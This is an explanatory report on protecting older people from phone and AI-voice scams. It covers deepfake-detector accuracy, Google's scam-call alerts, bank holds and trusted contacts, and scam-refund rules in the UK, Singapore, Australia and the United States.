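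The best scores come from a ranking of detectors published by Podonos, a company that keeps the correct answers secret. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) reproduce the October 2026 ranking in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. They work for the company whose detectors came first, each with three mistakes in 4,524 English clips. Thirteen of the 28 systems got at least 95% right, but one commercial detector missed 30.5% of the AI clips and another wrongly flagged 53.7% of the real clips it processed.

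Most companies in the ranking ran their own detectors and sent Podonos the answers. They can also see their score before deciding whether to publish it, so the ranking may leave out bad results. The published scores are for clean recordings. Podonos has prepared versions that imitate phone lines but had not published results for them by the end of October.

### Phone lines make detection harder

Phone lines cut off high-pitched sound, which can remove evidence that detection software uses. *SENTRY* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 1.25% for its own detector on full-range recordings and 5.05% on phone-quality ones. The two tests also used different voices, so the phone line may not explain the whole difference.

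Trapeznikov and colleagues provide an independent test. They ran a contest in which 12 teams submitted detectors without access to the recordings. The table shows the results for the winning team:

| AI recordings | AI clips caught | Real clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79% | 5% |
| Compressed or otherwise processed | 67% | 7% |
| Phone quality only | about 49% | 7% |
| Altered on purpose to evade detection | 39% | 8% |

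The phone-quality figure comes from the 67% group and is an estimate from the published averages. The organisers altered only the AI clips, so the false alarm rates might not hold if every real caller were also on a poor line.

The same detector caught nearly all the unaltered clips from ElevenLabs but fewer than half of those from two newer generators. It also wrongly flagged about 55% of the real recordings in an Arabic collection. A detector's false alarm rate can therefore be low on average but high for people who speak a particular language.

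Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, tested Microsoft's detectors on calls in which 80 people played honest customers and fraudsters. When set to wrongly flag 1% of real voices, the best detector overall caught 88% or 76% of synthetic voices, depending on how the voice entered the call. Training on realistic phone recordings helped more than using a larger model. These are Microsoft's figures, and they cover calls to a bank's call centre rather than to an older person's home.

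If the woman gets 1,000 calls, 20 of them from AI systems, these detectors would give very different results:

| Detector | AI callers caught | Human callers flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner, phone-quality audio | 10 of 20 | 69 of 980 | about 13% |
| Microsoft's detector, lower figure | 15 of 20 | 10 of 980 | about 60% |
| Leader of the Podonos ranking, clean audio | 20 of 20 | 1 of 980 | about 95% |

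The last row shows what a detector might achieve if it worked as well on phone calls as on clean recordings. But even a correct alarm shows only that the voice is artificial, and the caller may still be honest.

Sun and colleagues note that the same technology powers accessibility tools. If a man speaks through a computer, his friends' phones might flag him as a possible fraudster whenever he calls. A more accurate detector would flag him more reliably, so better detection won't solve the problem. An alert that describes only the voice ("This voice may be computer-generated") would be fairer than one that labels him a scammer, but frightened listeners might not notice the difference.

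### What the caller asks for

Software that checks the conversation turns speech into text or analyses the sound directly, and updates its estimate of the risk as the call continues. Suppose 1% of calls from unknown numbers are scams, and each of these remarks is more common in scam calls than in honest ones:

| What the caller has done so far | How many times more common in scams | Estimated chance of a scam |
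|---|---|---|
| Said hello | | 1% |
| Described an emergency | 5 | 5% |
| Asked for money today | 20 | 50% |
| Asked her to tell nobody | 10 | 91% |

These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the remarks as independent evidence, but the example shows why early warnings are difficult. If the phone alerts her at 50%, she gets the warning sooner, but half of the callers who reach that point are honest. Waiting until 90% reduces false alarms, but the warning may come after she has agreed to pay.

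*Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams* (2026) proposes this kind of repeated checking for scams against older people, using language models small enough to run on a phone. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) found that software could make useful predictions before a call ended. But the English test used scripted conversations and synthetic speech, and it didn't measure how soon the software reacted once the fraud had begun. The system ran faster than real time on servers, but the study didn't test it on phones.

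*One Size Fits All?* (2025) describes earlier research in which language models missed many scams and sometimes made things up. Tests on scripted scams may therefore overstate how well these systems would protect someone in a real conversation, where there are interruptions, background noise and unfamiliar stories.

### Google's call alerts are off by default

Google's Scam Detection already checks calls this way. It looks for speech patterns common in fraud, so it can warn about human callers as well as AI ones. Google's help page *Use Scam Detection* and its *Staying One Step Ahead* describe who can use it. PhoneArena reports that the version for text messages is on by default.

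| | Phone calls | Text messages |
|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | Yes |
| Countries | 12 | More than 20 |
| Phones | Pixel 6 and later in the US, Pixel 9 and later in 11 other countries, Samsung Galaxy S26 in the US | Android phones with Google Messages |
| Languages | Google lists countries only | Several, including English, Arabic, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish |

The extension to Samsung phones began in February 2026, according to Android Authority (2026). Google's list for calls gives countries but not languages, so it doesn't show whether a Spanish speaker in Texas would get useful alerts.

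If the software detects a likely scam, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a notification. The owner can then tap "End call" or "Not a scam". The phone doesn't hang up by itself, so the safeguard depends partly on the owner. She has to notice the alert while holding the phone to her ear, trust it over the caller and tap the right button. One focus group participant, talking about telling real callers from attackers, worried that "I'm going to hit the wrong button at some time".

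Google describes an IT worker who was talking to a supposed bank employee when the alert appeared. He hung up, opened his bank's app and found no suspicious charge. The alert helped because it made him check, which an older person could also do by ringing the bank. But Google chose the story, and we can't tell from one success how often people ignore alerts. Google warns on its help page that the feature is "not 100% accurate" but gives no rates for missed scams or false alarms. It also counts more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month across Android, but that figure includes ordinary spam and doesn't measure how many warnings were right.

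No published field trial appears to have tested whether call alerts reduce older people's losses. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that uses a simulated call from a fake prosecutor to test whether repeated alerts with explanations help more than a single warning. A trial with older people would also need to include genuine calls, to check whether the alerts make them hang up on legitimate callers such as their doctors.

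### Privacy and older phones

Software has to listen to a call to recognise a scam from what the caller says. Google says its software does this on the phone itself, without storing the audio or sending it anywhere, and never on calls with the owner's contacts. The phone also beeps at the start of a checked call and every few minutes, so that the other person knows the call is being checked. The version for text messages has different limits, and The Stack quotes Google as saying that it may briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages.

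Keeping the call feature off by default respects people who don't want software listening to them, but someone must then know about it, find the setting and turn it on. Older people who are confident with their phones, or who have a relative to help, are more likely to get the protection than those who live alone and rarely change a setting.

These alerts require a recent phone, which excludes many others who use a landline or an old mobile phone, although phone scams cost people aged 80 and over more than any other kind of scam. A phone company could instead analyse calls on its network, which would cover every handset. But it would then be processing private conversations outside the home, including those with doctors and family. *One Size Fits All?* proposes removing private details before the analysis, with settings that suit different users. Until a phone company offers something like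 this, the woman on her landline has to rely mainly on checks made before her phone rings.

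## Can banks and liability rules protect people who have already been deceived?

If the 75-year-old woman believes the voice on her landline, her bank may be the last company that can stop the $4,000 payment. The bank doesn't need to know whether the caller was an AI, and it can act while she is still convinced. But the money is hers, and most unusual-looking payments are legitimate.

Banks call this crime authorised push payment (APP) fraud because the customer sends the money herself. Her password, card and fingerprint are all genuine, so checks meant to catch thieves won't stop the payment. Criminals also coach their victims to lie when the bank asks questions. A caller posing as her grandson might tell her to say the money is for a new boiler.

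### What a bank can do before the money leaves

| Safeguard | How it works | What a coached customer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Payee-name check | Shows whether the name she typed matches the receiving account | Accept the caller's excuse for a mismatch |
| Transaction monitoring | Software flags payments that don't fit her habits or that resemble known scams | Insist that she meant to pay |
| Delay or hold | The bank waits hours or days before sending the money | Wait, or pay another way |
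| Spending limit | Caps what she can send in a day | Pay in instalments, or ask for a higher limit |
| Questions from staff | An employee asks what the payment is for | Repeat the cover story |
| Trusted contact | The bank rings someone she named in advance | Ask the bank not to ring |

A payee-name check could have warned the house buyer in Missouri that the account didn't belong to the title company. It does little if the fake grandson asks for money to go to "my lawyer, Mark Ellis" and a real Mark Ellis has let criminals use his account, because the name matches.

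Monitoring can work at both the sending and the receiving bank. The receiving bank might notice that a month-old account keeps getting money from retired people and is emptied within minutes. It can see that pattern whatever the woman tells her own bank.

However, scams make up a tiny share of the money banks move. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), puts them at £116 in every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the country's system for near-instant transfers. If a bank's software flagged 70% of scam money and 1% of legitimate money, it would flag about £81 in scam payments and £10,000 in legitimate payments for every £1 million sent. A bank can't block everything it flags, so it often asks the customer about the payment, but a customer coached by the scammer will lie.

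A delay can help even when bank staff believe the lie. A scammer posing as a grandson wants the money by the end of the afternoon, and by the next day the victim may well have spoken to her family. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than normal.

Three days may make little difference to a widower who has been writing to "Anna" for months, but his bank has more than one chance to persuade him. Romance scam victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what is happening, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. If a man would otherwise make ten equal payments and his bank convinces him after the second that it is a scam, he keeps 80% of the money he would have sent.

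Staff can also prepare for customers who have been coached by criminals. If an employee asks "What is this payment for?", the woman may repeat the story about the boiler. The employee could instead explain that criminals often tell customers to mention building work, and she might then recognise that this has just happened to her.

The bank shares its concern with the trusted contact and asks them to talk to the customer, but gives them no power over the account. The grandson's mother would be a good choice here because she could quickly find out that he was at work.

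### Holds and trusted contacts seem to reduce abuse

The best evidence on payment holds and trusted contacts comes from the United States, where privacy laws once made it difficult for financial firms to call a client's relatives. By 2020, 30 states had adopted provisions like those in a 2016 model law. These provisions let firms contact a trusted person and delay paying out an older client's money, typically for 15 to 25 days. Most states gave these powers mainly to brokers and investment advisers, and firms don't have to use them.

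States adopted the law at different times, so Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, compared changes in states that had adopted it with changes in states that had not. Financial firms' reports of suspected elder abuse fell by 3% of a standard deviation in the first year and 7% by the second. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary of the published version, puts the fall at 15%, which looks much larger partly because it is a percentage of the average level rather than of a standard deviation.

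Police records also showed fewer financial crimes against older people, especially high-value crimes, so the laws probably prevented some abuse. The drop in reports alone could just mean that a quick call to a relative had cleared up more cases. The laws' effect was strongest for socially isolated people, who may have had nobody else to notice a problem. According to the head of Alabama's securities division, financial professionals there handle nine out of ten cases by contacting a trusted person and use a hold as a last resort.

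An adviser who has known a client for years is better placed to notice odd behaviour than a bank whose customers pay through an app. Some states have extended these powers to banks anyway. Since January 2025, Florida has let banks delay suspicious payments if they train their staff first, and has protected them from liability if they act in good faith and with reasonable care (Florida Legislature, 2024). ABA Banking Journal (2025) describes a survey in which 52.4% of responding banks in states with hold laws wanted longer or more flexible holds.

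The number of honest payments these laws delay is unknown. Carlin and colleagues found no increase in regulatory action against advisers and, in the published version of their paper, no increase in customer complaints. This is somewhat reassuring, but a client whose money arrives two weeks late may be annoyed without making a formal complaint.

### Training for bank staff

The American organisation AARP, which represents people aged 50 and over, created an online course called BankSafe for bank and credit union employees. In a six-month pilot with more than 1,800 employees, Virginia Tech researchers compared those who took the course with those who did not. AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) reports these results:

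| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Total money saved | $900,915 | $54,384 |
| Money saved per employee | $865 | $70 |

The trained group was larger, so it is fairer to compare savings per employee. Trained employees saved twelve times as much each as untrained employees, but one case accounts for much of the difference. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that one customer avoided losing $500,000. The trained group must have handled this case, because the untrained group saved far less than that in total. Without it, trained employees saved about $385 each, between five and six times as much as untrained employees.

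Training therefore still looks useful, though its effect is uncertain because one case can change the result so much. AARP also says trained staff reported more than four times as many suspected incidents, but it doesn't say how many of those suspicions were wrong.

Next Avenue also reports that a family member was responsible in 70% of the cases where staff saved money. So the pilot is better evidence about catching relatives who steal than about convincing customers that an online friend isn't real.

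Persuasion sometimes works. AARP cites research in which more than half of potential victims avoided losing money when a third party stepped in. Some of them may already have had doubts and might have avoided the loss anyway.

### Who bears the loss?

If nobody stops the payment, the law decides whether the customer or a company bears the loss. Four countries have taken very different approaches:

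| Country | Main rules in late 2026 | Refund if the customer sent the money herself? |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Mandatory reimbursement since October 2024 | Usually, up to £85,000 |
| Singapore | Shared Responsibility Framework since December 2024, police restriction orders since July 2025 | Not under the framework |
| Australia | Scams Prevention Framework, with most duties starting on 31 March 2027 | Possible if a company broke its duties |
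| United States | Federal law on unauthorised transfers, state laws on holds | Usually not |

In the UK, the victim's bank must normally refund a fraudulent bank transfer within five business days, and the bank that received the money pays half, even if neither bank did anything wrong. If the woman lived in Britain and sent £3,000 by bank transfer, she would probably get it back, minus an excess of up to £100 that her bank could deduct. The scheme doesn't cover cash, so she would have no claim under it if she gave the same amount to a courier. It also excludes card payments, international transfers and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

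Banks can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly careless, for example by ignoring a specific warning. They can't use this exception, or deduct the excess, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that materially affected her ability to protect herself. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* explains that the PSR planned a refund limit of £415,000 but lowered it to £85,000 after parts of the banking industry objected. Someone who lost £200,000 could therefore be left without £115,000 of it, unless the bank chose to pay more.

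Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework covers a narrower kind of fraud. It applies when a criminal uses a fake message or website to steal someone's login details and then moves the money himself. The bank pays if it failed in certain duties, such as sending prompt alerts. If the bank met its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. The framework leaves out payments that victims make themselves, although The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* quotes a minister saying that these made up 86% of reported scams.

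American law makes a similar distinction. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 generally protects a customer if a thief tricks her into revealing her password and takes the money himself, but she usually bears the loss if he persuades her to send it. Some banks voluntarily refund customers in that situation, but she can't count on it.

Australia's framework will cover phone companies and online platforms as well as banks. According to Gilbert + Tobin (2026), the draft code requires banks to take part in payee-name checks, monitor transactions, warn customers about high-risk payments and limit those payments where appropriate. Companies that breach their duties can face penalties of up to A$50 million and claims for damages. Regulators can already act in some cases, and HSBC Australia received a $24.6 million fine over customer fraud protection in June 2026 (Prickett, 2026, *Australian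 regulator calls $24.6 million HSBC Australia fine a world first*).

The financial ombudsman will hear complaints under the framework from March 2027 (Martin, 2026, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*). In May 2026, the government proposed automatic refunds for verified losses under A$3,000. That would leave out many serious cases, since the median loss to investment scams in 2025 was A$7,000 (Switzer, 2026, *The government wants an instant $3,000 scam refund system for victims*). A joint submission from consumer groups calls for mandatory automatic refunds at a level that gives victims meaningful support (Consumer Action, 2026).

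The UK's approach is easier for an older victim than one that depends on fault. In Australia, she may have to go through a dispute over which company broke which duty to get a large loss back. The UK's approach also gives banks more reason to prevent scams, because a bank that pays for most scams saves money by preventing them in any way it can, while one that pays only when it breaks a rule has little financial reason to do more than the rule requires.

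### What has happened in the UK?

Between October 2024 and March 2026, banks returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, according to the PSR (2026). They closed 82% of claims within five business days. Frontier Economics, using a broader measure that includes many scams outside the rules, found that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses.

A victim's chance of a refund still depends on her bank. Under the broader measure, banks' refund rates ranged from 21% to 94%, although differences in how they record scams explain part of that gap. Banks also classed between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable, so the same 80-year-old could get the exemption at one bank but not at another.

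The value of APP scams also fell. It was about 21% lower in the first year of mandatory refunds than in 2023, or £73 million a year. Because the refund rules applied to every bank at once, there was no comparison group, and Frontier Economics can't say exactly how much of the fall the rules caused.

The estimate also counts only scams that victims reported within six months. UK Finance objects that this cutoff misses many romance and investment scams, which it says are increasing. Frontier Economics cites figures suggesting that investment scam victims may take up to 18 months on average to report the fraud. The rules generally give them 13 months, so some could lose their right to a refund before they realize they have been scammed.

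Some criminals seem to have moved to payments that the refund rules don't cover. Losses from international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. Cryptocurrency scams were already growing before the rules, so the rules may explain only part of that increase. This matters for any country thinking of copying the UK, given how much older Americans already lose through cryptocurrency.

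The financial benefits of the UK's rules are close to their costs. Frontier Economics estimates that the rules cost payment firms £44 million to £56 million a year, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If we add £18 million for scams prevented but not yet visible in the data, and subtract the £39 million increase in international scams, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

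That calculation probably understates the benefit to older people. It counts a refund as neutral, because the victim gains what the banks lose. But a retired person who can't earn back her savings may need £20,000 far more than a bank does. Frontier Economics also argues that scams would probably have increased without the new rules, and its figures exclude the benefit of preventing distress.

### Do refunds make people careless?

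Critics argue that people take less care with money they expect to get back, and that some will invent scams to claim a refund. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, warns that automatic small refunds without a caution rule could turn the country into a "honeypot" for scammers.

The UK data give this argument little support so far. Banks rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, falling to 2% in early 2026. Confirmed false claims made up 0.2% of the total. Both figures could be too low. Banks told Frontier Economics that carelessness is hard to prove, and a few suspected more false claims than they could confirm.

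The stronger reason for caution is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the refund policy, and a rule can't make people careless if they have never heard of it. The effect could grow as more people learn about the policy.

One trend does fit the critics' argument. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value scams such as fake sales of goods. Shoppers might have taken more risks because they expected a refund. But criminals might also have switched to smaller payments that banks were less likely to stop, or split one payment into several.

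Reimbursement could more plausibly make people careless about some scams than others. A man who sees a suspiciously cheap camera online may think his bank will cover him if it never arrives. A woman who thinks her grandson has crashed a car doesn't suspect fraud, so she isn't considering whether she'd get a refund. A small excess might make the shopper more careful, but it would only add to the grandmother's loss.

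The opposite argument is that whoever pays for fraud has a reason to prevent it. Until October 2024, the banks that received stolen money generally paid nothing towards refunds. After that changed, the five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%. Some of this difference might have appeared anyway, since unusually high rates often fall back towards the average. But many firms said the refund rules had led them to introduce or speed up fraud controls.

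The evidence favours making banks pay, at least for scams in which the victim doesn't realise she is taking a risk, but it doesn't show that banks alone should pay. Some of the people Frontier Economics consulted objected that the UK's rules put little pressure on the social media and phone companies through which many scams begin. In its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the PSR promises a report on the platforms that fraudsters use most. It also plans to consult on possible changes to the rules in December 2026, with a decision due in May 2027.

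Liability can also disadvantage older customers, because a bank that pays for its customers' mistakes has a reason to avoid people who seem likely to make them, or to question their payments more often. Frontier Economics found extra checks mainly on riskier payments and customers, including potentially vulnerable people, but only limited evidence of serious harm.

### Protection can humiliate people or help an abuser

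Someone who has managed her own money for 60 years may resent explaining a withdrawal to a cashier, especially if the money is for a wedding present. A mistaken hold on a payment can also make her miss a deadline for buying a house. If she stops trusting the bank, she may ignore its next warning even if it is correct.

Singapore's restriction orders interfere with people's choices far more than an ordinary hold. If police reasonably believe that a person is about to give money to a scammer, they can order banks to block the person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. The government wanted this power for victims who refuse to believe they are being scammed. An order lasts 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times. The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework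 for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025 in force*.

Police had issued only 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Ten of the 12 people had asked police for access to their own money for daily expenses, and police had agreed each time. A limit that left enough for food and bills would be less degrading, but the government has decided not to prioritise one because banks said it would require major changes to their systems. Two of the orders ended only because they had reached the maximum number of extensions, so six months without access may not be enough to change someone's mind.

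Singapore's scam losses fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Goh, 2026). The country recorded about 16,800 cases in those six months, so a dozen orders can't explain much of the fall.

Relatives are not always a safe alternative to police or bank staff, because a bank that automatically calls the nearest relative will sometimes alert the person who took the money. Carlin and colleagues cite a review of 1,051 reports of elder financial exploitation, in which strangers were suspects in 51% of cases and family members in 36%. The average loss was $50,200 when the suspect was someone the victim knew and $17,000 when it was a stranger.

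American firms don't have to call a trusted contact they suspect of exploiting the customer, but this protects her only if they suspect him. A customer could reduce the risk by naming two people who don't depend on each other, or someone with no claim on her estate. She could also let a relative see alerts about large payments without letting him make payments himself. That limits theft, but she still loses some privacy, and a controlling son could use the alerts to question what she buys.

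### Should protection depend on age?

American hold laws typically cover people aged 65 and over, as well as younger adults with certain impairments. An age limit is easy for staff to apply and gives firms a clear legal basis for stepping in, but it is a crude guide to who needs help. The minister in Singapore described one victim who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover at 64, while most of the very old people in the Rush University test ignored the fake government agency. Age limits also reinforce the idea that old people can't manage money, which may discourage capable people from accepting help.

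The UK's exemption depends on a person's circumstances rather than their age. This is fairer to a healthy 80-year-old and to a 40-year-old who has just lost her husband. But someone has to recognise the vulnerability, and many people won't want to describe an illness to their bank or may not know they have one. The PSR's *The story so far* reports that 14% of claims in the first three months came from people whom banks identified as vulnerable.

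Signs of risk in the payment itself, such as a first payment to a new account for ten times the usual amount, give a bank reason to act whatever the customer's age. The bank can also explain its decision without mentioning age. Australia's draft code would limit the harm from false alarms by requiring banks to undo a restriction as soon as practicable if they find there was no scam.

Some protections, such as payee-name checks and refunds, can cover everyone. People can use them without thinking of themselves as old, and they also help younger people, who report losing money to fraud more often than older people do. Long delays on every payment would be much harder to justify, because they would inconvenience millions of people to stop a small number of scams.

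A customer can choose stronger protection in advance. The woman could ask her bank to hold any payment above $1,000 to a new account for two days, and to call her daughter if she tries to cancel the rule. She would make this choice calmly, before a scammer was pressuring her. Cancelling the rule would also need a delay, or the fake grandson could talk her through switching it off. The main weakness is that people who consider themselves hard to fool probably won't sign up. Banks could address this by asking every new customer to choose a limit and a trusted contact.

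Surveys of older people's preferences should ask about specific protections, because someone may want her bank to watch for fraud and still object to a two-day wait for a gift to a grandchild.

### Helping people with dementia decide

An advance choice works less well if someone can no longer understand or remember it. One answer is supported decision-making, in which a person gets help to understand, make and communicate a choice instead of having somebody else make it. It draws on the 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Similarly, the law in England and Wales presumes that adults can make their own decisions, requires others to try to help them before treating them as unable to decide, and doesn't treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity.

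A man with early dementia might choose his sister as his supporter at the bank. He could keep one account with enough money for a week and spend it without being questioned. Before a larger payment, an employee could explain in short sentences who would receive the money and how much he would have left, with his sister present if he wanted her there. If he still wants to go ahead and can explain that he is giving £2,000 to his church, the bank should not stop him just because his sister disapproves.

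A scam makes it harder to judge whether a customer with dementia can manage his money, because he may understand the payment and be wrong only about who is asking for it. Being deceived does not show that he lacks mental capacity, since people without dementia also fall for scams. The bank could reasonably hold the payment while someone helps him check the story, without first deciding whether he is competent.

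If a customer can't make the decision even with help, someone with legal authority may have to make it for him, such as a person he appointed earlier under a power of attorney. A power of attorney gives a relative much more power than a trusted contact has. Rice Business describes an Alabama man who used one to take $500,000 from an elderly family member. Australian banks updated their guideline on financial abuse in September 2026, including its treatment of third-party authority over accounts (Martin, 2026, *Banks toughen financial abuse protections under new ABA guideline*). A bank that watches for unusual payments should therefore check a representative's payments as carefully as the customer's own.
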